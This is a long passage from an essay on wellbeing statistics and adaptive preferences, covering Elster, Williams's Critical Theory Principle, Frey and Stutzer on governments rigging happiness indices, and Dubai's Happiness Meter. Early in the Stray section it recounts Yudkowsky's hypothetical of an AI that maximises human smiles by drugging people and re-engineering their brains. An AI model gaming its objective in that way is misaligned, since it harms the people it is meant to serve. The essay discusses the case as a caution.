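Defenders of wellbeing reports differ in how much of this they would have to accept. The Financial Express' *Analysing the route to happiness* asked of Layard's work whether we should force people to consume illusions that made them happy. Layard's principle, as he states it, gives no reason to object except the unhappiness that compulsion would cause. Frijters and colleagues also require people to agree, to a reasonable extent, that their government exists for their combined wellbeing. After that, they judge policies by results. Requiring this consent would rule out drugging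 the public in secret, but it gives less protection against a government that first persuades people to approve. Governments have a motive to try, since Frijters and colleagues also report that wellbeing predicts votes for the party in power better than economic conditions do.

Burger and colleagues treat satisfaction as the headline measure but not the only target. Officials could instead aim to improve health, work and safety, none of which soma would improve. They also want separate indicators for inequality and sustainability. Barrington-Leigh adds fixed limits on resource use and waste, which protect future generations but do not help people who are deprived today and content.

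### Stray's proposal for platforms

*Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, recounts an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky that resembles soma. An AI system built to maximise human smiles starts with benevolent methods, then discovers that drugs work better, and may end by re-engineering people's brains. Companies were already using survey answers to steer much simpler systems when *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) proposed that companies steer by the wellbeing of communities.

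Facebook and YouTube provide two precedents. Around 2018, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found most meaningful, trained a model to predict meaningful interactions, and ranked posts accordingly. The company estimated that related changes to video cut time on the site by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. YouTube began adding satisfaction surveys to its measure of watch time in 2015. Stray found no record that either company had consulted its users about the change or published its effects on their wellbeing.

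Under Stray's proposal, a company first identifies the community it affects, which may include people who don't use the product. The company and members of that community choose a wellbeing measure, which the company uses to judge the product team and adjust the algorithm's goal. The company then checks what happened to people and revises the measure if necessary, doing all of this publicly. Stray thinks personal settings are not enough, because most users keep the defaults and choices that suit each person can still add up to a bad result for everyone.

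He recognises that a measure changes meaning once people aim at it. A fall in measured polarisation, for example, might only reflect minority voices going silent. He recommends monitoring the measure, changing it often, and leaving people free to revise the system's goal. This helps against publishers who game the rankings, but less against a platform that changes its users' standards, because each new survey goes to the same users, whose standards have already changed.

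Stray also discusses a study design, taken from an engineering standard, that compares users with non-users before and after a change to the algorithm. He knew of no published example. The comparison would show whether the platform had caused a rise in reported wellbeing, but not whether it had done so by improving its users' lives or by lowering their expectations.

One of Stray's examples shows how quickly tastes can adapt to a platform. When YouTube stopped recommending lurid, tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above its earlier level. A YouTube executive explained that once those videos were harder to find, people looked for more satisfying ones. That may well be true, but the viewers whose behaviour vindicated the decision had by then spent three months with the changed recommendations.

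## The view that contentment counts only if power did not produce it

Hedonists need not care whether YouTube's recommendations improved or its viewers' tastes changed, and capability theorists would look at what happened to the viewers' lives. Other philosophers think the history of a preference determines how much it should count. Jon Elster asks whether people formed the preference themselves, while political philosophers ask whether someone else formed it for them and now relies on it.

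### The fox did not decide to stop wanting grapes

Wanting what one cannot get is frustrating, and Elster's essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982) distinguishes two ways of relieving the frustration. In *character planning*, which the Stoics and Buddhists recommended, a person understands her frustration and deliberately sets out to change her wants. Alternatively, her wants may shrink through a process that Elster says works "behind my back", much as a drive does, as when the fox who cannot reach the grapes decides they are sour. Elster thinks that someone who plans her character can remain *autonomous*, meaning that her wants are her own, while someone who adapts as the fox does is less autonomous.

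The results often differ too. A man in a disappointing marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, or learn to value the good points of the woman who accepted him. Adaptation tends to produce the first response, because it runs down whatever is out of reach. It also tends to overshoot, so that people want less than they could have.

Elster uses the Industrial Revolution to argue that autonomy can matter more than satisfaction. Suppose that industry improved workers' lives but raised their hopes even faster, as the schools do under policy C. The workers would not want to go back, yet they are less satisfied than their grandparents were. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must conclude that Britain should have stayed as it was. Elster finds this unacceptable, because the change that frustrated the workers also freed them from wanting only what they had. He compares adaptation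 to a tranquilliser that people give themselves. He admits that the argument has a gap, since some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes of getting ahead, and a utilitarian could reasonably discount frustration that rests on a mistake.

### Telling an adapted want from a chosen one

The argument needs some way of recognising adapted wants, and Elster suggests several. One is to see whether a want reverses when circumstances do. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like, or may only have got used to it. If he goes back to the farm and soon prefers farming again, he had probably just got used to the city. Freedom to do otherwise is a sign that a want is not adapted. If a villager knows she could leave and still wants to stay, her want does not come from having no choice. Wanting some things she can't have is also a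 good sign, since it shows that she does not adapt all her wants to her options.

Under Elster's most exact test, someone who loses an option may become indifferent between things she used to rank, because she no longer needs to compare them, but she should not reverse a firm preference. Elster imagines a free civilian who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, the civilian prefers being a guard to being free, and being free to being a prisoner. The reversal suggests that losing his freedom has reshaped his preferences. The test could still give the wrong answer, since learning what camps are like could also have changed his ranking.

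These tests require knowing what else a person would like, how she ranks it and whether she could leave, and a survey answer of 7 contains none of this. Passing the tests also proves little, because wants have disreputable causes other than adaptation. Elster admits that he has no criterion for autonomous wants.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that without such a criterion Elster cannot explain what is wrong with adaptation. The fault can't be that the process is unconscious, since nobody consciously decides to be hungry or sleepy. Nor can it be that adaptation bypasses a person's higher-order desires (her desires about what to desire), because an oppressive upbringing can shape those too. In an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife dislikes washing the dishes but wants to be a wife who doesn't mind. If she suppresses her dislike,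 she brings her feelings into line with her higher-order desire, but we may still think that her upbringing determined the outcome.

Colburn's own answer is *covert influence*, influence that could no longer explain a person's want if she knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People in the audience come to want ice cream and assume they want it because it is nice. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find their own reasons for wanting it or regard the want as an alien craving. Likewise, the fox could not go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew his only reason for thinking so was that he couldn't reach them. Character planning is never covert, because the planner knows what she is doing.

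This line is clearer than Elster's, though many people are borderline cases. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey mentions those who burn old photographs or tell themselves to grow up, and who shape their wants deliberately but not very systematically. Colburn's test also permits some influences that critics of policy B would want to condemn. A citizen may know that the state blocks foreign news and still hope for little, because she doesn't know what she would have learned from it. Colburn presents freedom from covert influence as one requirement of independence and leaves open whether there are others. Open censorship suggests that there are, and that they concern who has power over whom.

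### What a state owes each of its subjects

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, starts from politics instead of psychology. He thinks the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation, because people can't settle any other question until they have settled that one. A state that imposes order by terror becomes part of the problem. So a state must be able to explain to the people it rules how its power differs from mere domination, and it can't do this by pointing to its strength. Williams calls this requirement the *Basic Legitimation Demand*.

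The state owes this explanation to each subject. If A coerces B and also maintains that B would be wrong to fight back, A is claiming to do something other than wage war, and that claim calls for a justification addressed to B. The Spartans made no such claim to the helots, whom they had enslaved, and at one period new officials renewed a declaration of war on them. Helots who revolted were simply fighting back. Some critics think that Williams has assumed a moral principle of human equality without saying so. Hall, in *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand*, replies that the state brings the demand on itself by claiming people's allegiance.

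Hall stresses that Williams expected anarchists and bandits to reject the answer, and required only that a substantial number of people find it acceptable. Williams also treated legitimacy as a matter of degree. He thought what counts as acceptable depends on the period, and that only some form of liberal state is acceptable today, partly because people no longer believe the old stories that justified hierarchy.

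A government that maximises wellbeing reports has an answer when asked to justify its rule. It can say that people should accept its rule because their lives go well under it, as they themselves confirm. This answer has the merit of appealing to people's own judgement. But a government can raise the national average while a minority becomes worse off, and the average does not help it justify its rule to that minority.

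### The Critical Theory Principle

A state can drill people into accepting its power, so Williams holds that this power needs a justification even if no one asks for one. For the same reason he adds the *Critical Theory Principle*, under which people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that same power produced it. He thinks the principle applies easily to people who accept that their race or sex justifies their disadvantage.

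*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) discusses a fuller version from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*. In it, disadvantaged people ask themselves why they think the system is just, and find that they learned this from their instructors. They trust the instructors because the system gave the instructors authority, and they trust the system because of what the instructors taught. If they find no independent reason for their belief, and see that somebody's power is its only cause, they have no reason to keep it.

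Better statistics might solve the circularity if it is only a problem of evidence, but the Critical Theory Principle applies even to perfect data. Suppose people under policy B sincerely accept the government's right to rule because they are satisfied. Their satisfaction comes from the censorship, so their acceptance is a product of the power it is meant to justify. Under policy A, the government could justify its rule by citing the clinics, even without the survey. Under policy B, it would have no other justification to offer. It would lose its claim to be obeyed as well as a piece of evidence, and by Williams's reasoning its rule would be closer to plain coercion.

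Contentment is different from acceptance, however. A person can be content and still think that the government has no right to rule, or be miserable but loyal. The principle applies to contentment only when a government uses contentment to justify its rule. It does not apply to a government that only collects wellbeing data to plan its health service.

### Who produced the contentment, how, and for whose benefit

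The principle covers fewer cases than Elster's theory. Elster would distrust the contentment of a farmer who has resigned herself to thin soil. But no ruler produced that contentment, so the principle gives no reason to discount it. Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, is a harder case. If the kiln owner's power over her led her to accept unequal pay, he cannot cite her acceptance in his defence. A government that played no part in this could apparently cite it, unless failing to enforce equal pay counts as playing a part. The principle's narrow scope is a serious limit, because much of the contentment that worried Sen comes from custom and family life.

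The means a state uses also matter. Under policy B, the state uses the law to stop broadcasters from carrying the news. Under policy C, it may also use the law, to make children attend school, but pupils who can read have more ways to check what their government tells them. Schooling also lowers reported wellbeing, so the government has less contentment to cite.

The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster objects that rulers may benefit from people's contentment without having produced it. He argues that people adapt because frustration is hard to bear, and that rulers can instil such attitudes only if they aren't deliberately trying to.

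This is a good reply to anyone who suspects that every contented population was deliberately manipulated, but it is weaker against a wellbeing-optimising system. Officials who keep whichever programmes raise wellbeing reports will tend to keep those that teach resignation, even if nobody planned it. The officials' gain then does help explain why people are content, because it explains why the programmes that made them content still exist.

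### Influence without force

Williams wrote about coercive power, but much of what shapes people's expectations involves no threats. Some of it still depends indirectly on force. Aytac points out that a state that intimidates rival news outlets gains power over the audience without threatening anyone in it, and that schools can indoctrinate children because the law compels them to attend.

A platform that changes its users' tastes doesn't compel anyone. Users may leave, and the company doesn't claim that leaving would be wrong, so it doesn't owe them the kind of justification that a state owes its subjects. As Aytac notes, Williams was open to a wider notion of coercion, which could include keeping people from hearing of other options, or arrangements that unintentionally limit some group's opportunities. Under that notion, a system that never recommends certain videos might count as coercive,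 but so might a library whose small budget limits the books it offers.

There is no need to stretch the word "power" to cover subtler influence. Trust in the system and trust in its instructors support each other in the same circular way whether the instructors used threats, flattery or a well-tuned algorithm. Satisfaction that a company has cultivated is not independent proof that it serves people well, which was also Galbraith's complaint about producers. Without coercion, critics lose only the political charge that the company rules people without right. Colburn would add that an influence undermines users' autonomy if it works only because they are unaware of it.

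### If all acceptance has causes

All schooling and culture shape what people accept. Liberal states teach liberal values in compulsory schools, and Williams says that our convictions are largely products of history. He adds that the liberal idea of the person comes from the same forces that have made liberal states the only acceptable ones. If acceptance stopped counting whenever state power had contributed to it, no state could be legitimate. Williams saw this problem and thought the difficulty lay in deciding what counts as "produced by" power.

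The version in *Truth and Truthfulness* suggests an answer, since it concerns beliefs that only power supports. A pupil who learns at a state school that vaccines prevent measles can later compare death rates or ask a foreign doctor, so her belief could survive her finding out where it came from. A pupil who learns from teachers appointed by the president that the president is wise may have nobody else to ask. Independent sources of information are therefore essential. Williams thinks that liberals value free speech first of all because citizens need to know whether their state is meeting the demand for justification.

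Mixed cases are probably the most common. Suppose a government builds a few clinics and blocks some of the news. As a result, people's outcomes rise by one point, their aspirations fall by one, and their reported wellbeing rises from 5 to 7. The whole rise counts if the principle excludes only approval caused entirely by the government's power over the news, but none of it counts if the principle also excludes approval that this power partly caused. Counting half would be sensible because legitimacy comes in degrees, but that requires estimating what people would have reported if the news had got through.

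A preference need not be discredited because coercion produced it. Breakey imagines a woman called Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and loves the game, and anyone who took it away would harm her. Breakey also discusses the philosopher Donald Bruckner's view that a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, however she acquired it. As with the man whose schooling taught him to despise politics, Amy's love of tennis matters to how others should treat her now, but it does not excuse her parents. The Critical Theory Principle is about excuses like theirs.

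Reflection is a less reliable test when power has shaped the way people reflect. Friedman's dishwashing wife might examine her obedience and endorse it, because her upbringing also gave her the standards she judges it by. Her contentment would then pass Bruckner's test, though it is the kind that most worries critics. Colburn requires reflection to be free of covert influence, but someone has to establish that it is, and the wife's own judgement of this may be compromised too.

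Williams's questions are more modest. People need only ask whether they have any evidence outside their instructors' control, and they can often answer this without first purifying their values. Under a thorough version of policy B, however, they would have no such evidence and might never think to ask. In the introduction to Williams's book, Geoffrey Hawthorn concedes that we must hope the disadvantaged can recognize how they came to accept their position.

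### Does the principle fit Williams's own theory?

Williams wanted political standards to come from politics itself, above all from the difference between ruling people and dominating them. Aytac argues that the Critical Theory Principle instead tests whether people's beliefs have a non-circular basis. He thinks their beliefs can lack such a basis even when nobody is dominating them.

In his example, a ruler discriminates against a group of outsiders. This makes the other citizens, the insiders, identify with the ruler and so accept the ruler's claims. This is plausible, since experiments have shown that even minimal divisions into groups lead people to favour their own. The ruler's power has produced the insiders' acceptance, so by Williams's principle that acceptance does not count. But the ruler is coercing the outsiders, not the insiders, and may share the insiders' bias. Aytac compares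 the insiders to a woman who becomes careless about her safety after the police arrest an attacker. The police have influenced her without coercing her.

Aytac would therefore discount acceptance only if the power that produced it is also exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. This amendment makes Williams's theory more consistent and still covers indoctrination and censorship, but it would have a serious drawback for judging wellbeing reports. Suppose the insiders are 80 per cent of the population and the discrimination raises their reports from 5 to 7, while the outsiders' reports fall from 5 to 3. The national average rises from 5 to 6.2, and under the amended principle the government may cite the insiders' approval. It still owes the outsiders a justification under the Basic Legitimation Demand, and Aytac accepts that such a state may be only partly legitimate.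 But anyone who does not share Williams's aim of deriving standards from politics can keep the original principle as a rule about circular reasoning.

### Degrees of self-determination

A writer on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, proposes judging a change in someone's values by how far that person directed it. The test concerns the process because the results are hard to judge fairly. The person will assess the change by her new values, while her earlier self would have used the old ones.

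The proposal compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects that he is missing something, spends weeks listening and going to concerts, and could stop whenever he liked. The second joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to instil the taste. The third watches whatever a video platform recommends and ends up obsessed. Whether each change is legitimate depends on how freely the person entered into it and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. The first person's change passes this test, the cult member's fails, and the platform user's falls somewhere in between, because that person never set out to like jazz but faced nothing like the cult's pressure.

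This proposal handles steering without coercion better than the Critical Theory Principle does, and it gives platforms improvements to make, such as letting users see and reset what the system has learned about them. It also rules out policy B, because people can hardly redirect an influence that works by keeping them ignorant. Schooling is a harder case, since children neither choose it nor can stop it, and the proposal's author wants to test it against cases from education and parenting.

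One critic replied that people who move to a new social group routinely absorb its values, and that this is usually fine. The critic then suggested that a change is illegitimate if something physically interferes with the brain. But antidepressants do that, and few people would call recovery from depression illegitimate. Requiring consent does not settle the matter either, since a patient may agree to a drug without knowing that it will harm her. A series of changes can also end in disaster even if the person consents to each one. Someone who accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly more murderous will be readier to take the next one.

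Another critic questioned whether people must be able to stop a change partway. Crossing a hanging bridge may be worthwhile even if it is dangerous to halt halfway, and the same may be true of some changes that a person would approve of both now and with fuller knowledge. The author granted that the test would sometimes rule out good changes, even a button that made everyone peaceful, but thought that abandoning it would risk much worse changes. It is also unclear how to find out what a better-informed version of someone would approve of, or whether there is only one such version.

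That caution is reasonable when a government wants to change the hopes of a whole population. Officials would have to tell people what a programme does to their expectations and let them end it, and policy B would probably not work under those conditions. Even a programme that survived a vote would be self-directed only for the majority. People who voted against it would have no more control over their own hopes than if nobody had asked them.

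## The view that wellbeing data should inform citizens and not grade governments

Elster and Williams asked where people's contentment comes from. The economists Bruno Frey, Alois Stutzer and Jana Gallus ask what happens to a survey once a government's reputation depends on it. Frey and Stutzer have studied happiness since the 1990s, and they think people's answers are a good guide to how their lives are going as long as nothing depends on the answers. In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, Frey and Gallus (2013) argue that when a government makes a national happiness index its main goal, citizens and officials both gain a reason to distort the index, so it stops being reliable even if it was accurate before.

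### How a target spoils the index

A left-wing voter under a right-wing government can protest by understating her happiness to the interviewer, and a government supporter can overstate hers. Neither risks anything, because nobody can check. Frey and Gallus don't predict whether the index will be too high or too low, since that depends on how many people exaggerate in each direction. Suppose 40 per cent of people support the government and add a point, 25 per cent oppose it and subtract one, and the rest answer honestly. The average is then 0.15 too high. If the opposition takes power and nobody changes sides, the average becomes 0.15 too low, so the index falls by 0.3 although nobody's life has changed.

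Money could have a similar effect. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The use of happiness research for public policy*, imagine a country that sends more funds to its unhappier regions, whose residents could then attract money by claiming to be miserable.

This half of the argument is weaker. In a survey of 5,000 people, a respondent who lowers her answer by four points moves the average by less than a thousandth of a point, so she gains almost nothing by lying. She might lie anyway, just as people vote even though one vote rarely decides an election, but Frey and Gallus offer no survey data showing that respondents do this. Partisans may also be happier when their own side governs, and an analyst could not distinguish that from strategic answering.

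Governments have more to gain and more ways of doing it. The three economists describe opportunities at every stage.

| Stage | What a government can do |
|---|---|
| Before the survey | Influence how people see the economy, mainly through the media |
| Questionnaire | Reorder the questions, since asking about politics first can lower the answers |
| Sample | Leave out prisoners or the mentally ill, and include tourists |
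| Fieldwork | Pursue non-respondents who are probably happy and ignore the others |
| Data cleaning | Discard very low answers as insincere, or alter, delete and invent answers |
| Publication | Change the weights in the index, or adopt a more flattering measure |

Some of these methods need no false data. Suppose interviewers approach 500 people in prosperous districts, where the average answer is 7, and 500 in districts with high unemployment, where it is 5. At first 300 people in each group respond, giving a correct average of 6. The interviewers then go back to the prosperous districts only and persuade another 150 people to respond, which raises the average to 6.2.

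Most rows of the table concern bad measurement, the problem Policy D illustrated. The first row is different, because a government that changes how people see the economy may change how satisfied they are. That is closer to Policy B, under which people's hopes fall and they report their satisfaction sincerely.

Frey and his co-authors support the prediction with examples from economic statistics. In the 1980s Britain tied its headline unemployment figure to the number of people claiming benefits, so each restriction on claims also reduced official unemployment. One critic found that all but one of the changes had pushed the figure down. Some European governments used creative accounting to qualify for the euro. None of these cases involves a happiness index, but they make it likely that governments would treat one the same way.

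Frey (2012), in *Happiness And Public Policies*, thinks that national income is less exposed to manipulation than wellbeing surveys are. Much of it comes from market transactions, which statisticians can observe. To mislead them, a shopper would have to buy things she didn't want, whereas a false survey answer costs nothing. But Frey also notes that some governments have inflated national income by counting parts of the shadow economy.

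### Citizens as metric stations

Frey and Stutzer would oppose maximising the index even if nobody could rig it. Under the budget rule of Frijters and colleagues, citizens' role is to supply satisfaction scores. Stutzer (2019) writes in *Happiness and Public Policy* that this reduces them to "metric stations", and he and Frey call it a "burlesque" of individual sovereignty.

Frijters and colleagues also appeal to agency, because their approach lets citizens judge their own lives. Stutzer thinks agency also includes deciding what the government should aim at. Some people care more about faith or freedom than about happiness, and they can't say so in a satisfaction survey.

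Having a say can also be satisfying in itself, which Frey and Stutzer call *procedural utility*. Stutzer cites an experiment in which a researcher randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects through representatives or by a vote of all the villagers. The two methods produced similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair. In Switzerland, people report higher life satisfaction in cantons with more direct democracy, and the link is stronger for citizens than for resident foreigners, who can't vote.

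This evidence also fits the opposing view, because a government that aimed to maximise satisfaction could hold more referendums as long as they raised the average. To explain why it would be wrong to abolish votes that didn't raise it, Stutzer has to rely on the claim that citizens are entitled to decide.

Adaptation raises a similar problem. If two people suffer the same injury in a car crash and one gets used to it faster, a court that compensates lost happiness will pay her less. Accident victims then have a reason to claim they are adapting slowly. Frey and Stutzer argue that a society has to decide whether adaptation should count at all, and that it cannot settle this by calculating total happiness.

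### Rules and debate instead of a target

Their alternative is to let citizens agree on the rules under which governments act, ideally before they know their own position. Someone who doesn't know whether she will have an accident, or how fast she would adapt to it, has reason to choose a compensation rule that treats everyone fairly. Politicians then compete for votes within the rules.

Happiness research can help with both stages. Citizens can learn something about what direct democracy does for people from comparisons between Swiss cantons. In everyday politics, researchers can estimate the cost of airport noise by comparing the drop in satisfaction it causes with the rise that extra income brings. Stutzer welcomes such estimates and accepts much of what Frijters and colleagues say about their usefulness. He wants the estimates to be debated publicly alongside other arguments, not turned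 into decisions by a formula.

In debate, a parliament can consider conflicting studies that a budget rule would have to reduce to a single number. Britain's 1972 school-leaving reform is an example. Frijters and colleagues list the extra year of schooling as a small loss in satisfaction. Stutzer points out that an earlier study of the same reform found a gain, and he doubts that either result would apply to a different policy, such as starting school earlier.

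The line between informing citizens and grading governments is less firm than it sounds. Frey and Stutzer hope that publishing a happiness index next to national income would sharpen competition between parties, because politicians would have to defend their record by a better measure. But if voters judge governments by the index, officials have a reason to rig it even if it is not an official target. The proposal makes most sense as a matter of degree, because people gain less by distorting any one number when less depends on it.

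### What a ruler gains from satisfied citizens

Rulers who face no contested elections also benefit when people are satisfied. *Happy citizens trust their rulers* (Zhang, Howley and Hetschko, 2025) analysed 77,891 observations from 2012 to 2018, taken from a Chinese survey that returned to the same adults every two years. People rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 5 and their trust in county officials from 0 to 10.

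Satisfied people trusted officials more, but trust might make people satisfied, or cheerful people might rate everything highly. The researchers therefore compared each person's answers over time and used three sources of changes in satisfaction that had nothing to do with government: how attractive the interviewer found the person, whether the person had felt physical discomfort in the past two weeks, and how close older people were to their children. All three gave similar results. On the most cautious estimate, raising satisfaction by one standard deviation, about one point, raises trust by 0.92 points, almost twice the gap in trust between Communist Party members and other people.

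The estimated effect of satisfaction on trust is much smaller without these three sources. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the survey answers, which is plausible, but their larger estimate assumes that looks, minor illness and family ties affect trust only through satisfaction. Fear could also lead people to overstate their trust, although those who had recently had bad dealings with officials did report less trust.

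Trust is valuable to the government. In 2014 interviewers asked people what they would do if the government treated them unfairly, for instance by demolishing their home. About 19 per cent chose a response such as protesting or complaining publicly, and people with less trust were more likely to choose one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that even an authoritarian government has an incentive to make people happy. But officials gained trust from satisfaction they had not produced, since they had not cured anyone's cough or improved anyone's looks. If satisfaction builds trust whatever its source, a ruler can gain as much by lowering people's hopes as by building clinics. The result gives rulers less reason to falsify an index, because a false average does not make anyone more satisfied.

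The researchers also say that feelings reported in surveys are harder to manipulate than official statistics such as GDP, while Frey takes the opposite view. They may disagree because Frey has in mind an index that a government compiles and has promised to raise, whereas a university institute runs the Chinese survey.

### Dubai's Happiness Meter

Dubai has an official score of the kind Frey warns about, though it covers a narrower subject. Since 2015 customers at service counters and on websites and apps have been able to press a happy, neutral or unhappy face. Geray (2019), in *Smart Dubai Happiness Meter*, a case study from the office that ran the scheme, counts 22.5 million votes by the end of 2018. Smart Dubai (2019) announced a score of 90 per cent for 2018 and a target of 95 per cent by 2021. Digital Dubai's *Happiness Meter* page now gives a total of 58 million votes and an index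 of 96 per cent for 2023.

Such a meter can show where and when a service annoys people. Dubai's version records the counter and the time, and customers had left more than 650,000 comments by the end of 2018. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that in a hospital emergency department that tried similar buttons, staff ratings worsened as more patients waited for a bed. Managers can act on this information quickly, and it matters little whether the voters had high or low hopes for their lives.

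The meter can't show how well people's lives are going. CNN reported that the World Happiness Report ranked the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, 21st in 2017, when Dubai put its own score at 90 per cent. The two figures don't conflict, because someone can be pleased with how quickly a clerk renewed her permit and still be unhappy. The meter also misses anyone who doesn't use the services. Middle East Eye's *UAE* quotes Human Rights Watch on employers who confine domestic workers to the house, and those workers are unlikely to reach a counter. CNN also noted that rights groups accuse the country of detaining critics of the government, which could make people wary of pressing the unhappy face.

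In 2018 votes at service centres made up 70 per cent of the index, and the "rate of interactions" with the meter on digital channels made up the other 30 per cent. If that rate measures how often people used the meter, more clicking would raise the index without making anybody happier. For example, if the service centres scored 90, raising the digital usage score from 70 to 100 would lift the index from 84 to 93.

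Agencies have reason to care about their scores, because Smart Dubai publishes rankings. Geray counts the incentive to climb them as a benefit, although according to the meter's page its purpose is not to create competition. The electricity and water authority scored 83.49 per cent for 2017, according to Emirates 24/7's *DEWA, Dubai Police, Dubai Municipality top Smart Dubai’s ‘Happiness Meter’*, and 94.87 per cent for 2018. It may have improved its service that much in a year, or its staff may have become better at inviting satisfied customers to vote. The published scores are consistent with either explanation, as is the rise from 90 to 96 per cent. Dubai was redesigning many services in this period, so some of the rise may well reflect better service.

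Dubai has also tested measuring customers' happiness without asking them to vote. ACCA (2019) described a pilot that used facial recognition on customers as they finished at a service centre. A camera would make it harder for them to answer strategically, but it would also turn them almost literally into metric stations, since they would no longer choose which face to press.

### Independent offices, rival indices and elections

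Defenders of a headline index can reply that good administration would prevent most of this. An independent statistical office could fix the questions and the sample in advance, much as an independent central bank sets interest rates. Frey and Stutzer suggest this, but Frey doubts that any public body can escape political pressure entirely, and he warns that academics who expose manipulation may lose research funds or posts. Even a perfectly independent office would protect the survey only from the later stages in the table, so under policy B it would accurately report the 7.

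Frey's preferred safeguard is for trade unions, environmental groups and others to publish competing happiness indices and argue about which best captures people's wellbeing. A government would find it hard to rig them all, and a figure that differed from the rest would attract attention. But the publishers have to be independent. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves results of 2024 Dubai Government Customer and Employee* (2025) lists separate scores for customers, employees and mystery shoppers, who pose as customers to test a service, but all three come from one government programme.

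Burger and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that politicians can point to whichever of many indicators has improved. If ten unrelated indicators are each as likely to rise as to fall, the chance that at least one rises is about 99.9 per cent. Competing surveys therefore make a fall harder to hide, but they also make it easier to find something that has improved. They don't correct for people having lowered their hopes, because a trade union's survey would question the same people as the government's.

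Frey and Stutzer leave the final judgment to voters, but governments also try to shape voters' views. Frey says citizens learn about the economy largely from media that repeat official figures. Voters also credit or blame governments for events those governments didn't cause. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which college football wins and the death of a spouse changed people's support for those in office. After ten years of policy B, an election victory would be little better than a high satisfaction score as independent evidence.

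Elections do have two advantages. Opposition parties have a motive to find out what the government is hiding and tell voters. And a voter can be content with her own life and still vote against a government because it lies. Both advantages depend on rivals being free to speak. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, call party competition a prerequisite for citizens to benefit from happiness research.

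Stutzer thinks that when people choose their basic rules, before any government has a stake in the answer, they should settle whether a state may manipulate their expectations. That would be the right time to decide, but the people who write actual constitutions grew up under an earlier government that had already influenced their expectations.

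## The view that adapted contentment can be reasonable

Circumstances shape everyone's expectations, so a person who has adapted to hers does not necessarily misjudge them. Several philosophers argue that lowering one's hopes is often sensible, and that outsiders who treat contented people as deluded may know less about their lives than the people themselves do. This is a reason not to dismiss what people say merely because they have adapted, though it doesn't excuse a government that keeps hopes low.

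### Giving up on the pump

The farmer rated her life at 5 when she hoped for an irrigation pump and at 7 after ten years of refusals, though her harvest was the same. Breakey distinguishes several changes that could explain the higher rating. She may have stopped wanting the pump because wanting it only made her unhappy. Like the fox, she may have persuaded herself of something false, such as that pumps ruin the soil. She may still want a pump but habitually dwell on the noise and expense, a habit she would drop as soon as someone offered her one. Or she may be resigned, still wanting the pump but convinced that nothing she does will help or that her wishes don't matter.

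Breakey defends only the first change, which he calls *Hellenistic adaptation* after the Stoics and Epicureans. It need not be deliberate, but the farmer has to be aware, on some level, that her efforts are failing and that she has no reason to expect better. He argues that wanting the pump is unpleasant in itself, brings disappointment and worry, and competes with her desires for things she could get. He adds that giving up impossible wishes can bring people closer to what is good for them, as when a child stops wishing to fly. Unlike flight, though, a pump is something many other farmers have. His argument shows that she is wise to stop wanting one but leaves open whether someone should have supplied it.

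The resigned farmer is not happy, so if she answers candidly she will still say 5. Breakey suggests that people facing widespread powerlessness tend to become resigned, not content, which may mean that people need some control over their lives and never fully adapt to lacking it. If so, some of the worst deprivation would show up in surveys. That may be too hopeful, since a woman raised to believe that her happiness doesn't matter may also have learned not to complain to interviewers.

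Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, denies that adaptive preferences are a special moral category, whereas most theorists treat them as an exception to the rule that preferences matter. Comparing two women who accept unequal pay supports his view. One accepts it because she has never known anything else, and the other accepts it after working abroad for equal pay, but their pay is equally unfair. The first woman's adaptation may help explain why she doesn't protest, but it doesn't strengthen the case for paying her properly.

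### Accepting a bad bargain

A person may accept one constraint to avoid something worse. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), the philosopher Jessica Begon returns to Sen's widows near Calcutta and takes up Serene Khader's point that if a widow's circumstances are unlikely to change, it may be rational for her to go hungry so that her children can eat. She may care more about them than about herself, or expect them to look after her later. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* gives the example of a mother who wants her daughter to marry a financially stable man because she cannot feed the girl herself.

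The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to Western feminists who see women in poor countries as "dupes of patriarchy". A woman may dislike a restriction but accept it because she could not otherwise have a marriage or her neighbours' respect. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, quotes researchers who say that teenage girls in sub-Saharan Africa struggle to finish school because they cannot make decisions about their own lives. Officials who think girls leave school because they lack confidence will offer them training, which won't help if the girls leave because their families need their wages.

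Khader still wants public institutions to act. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes her approach as "deliberative perfectionist", meaning that institutions promote human flourishing in a way that respects women's agency and serves their own deeply held desires. She needs some account of flourishing because, as she argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009), testing whether people formed their preferences autonomously picks out the wrong preferences. Begon gives an example in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*. Two women may never have thought about genital cutting, one wanting to undergo it and the other not, but only the first woman's preference is a cause for concern.

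*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* concludes that clear cases of forced choice are not adaptive preferences, much as Baber argued about Nussbaum's examples. The mother could still rate her life at 2, so her case gives no reason to distrust a high wellbeing report.

### What disabled people report and what others expect

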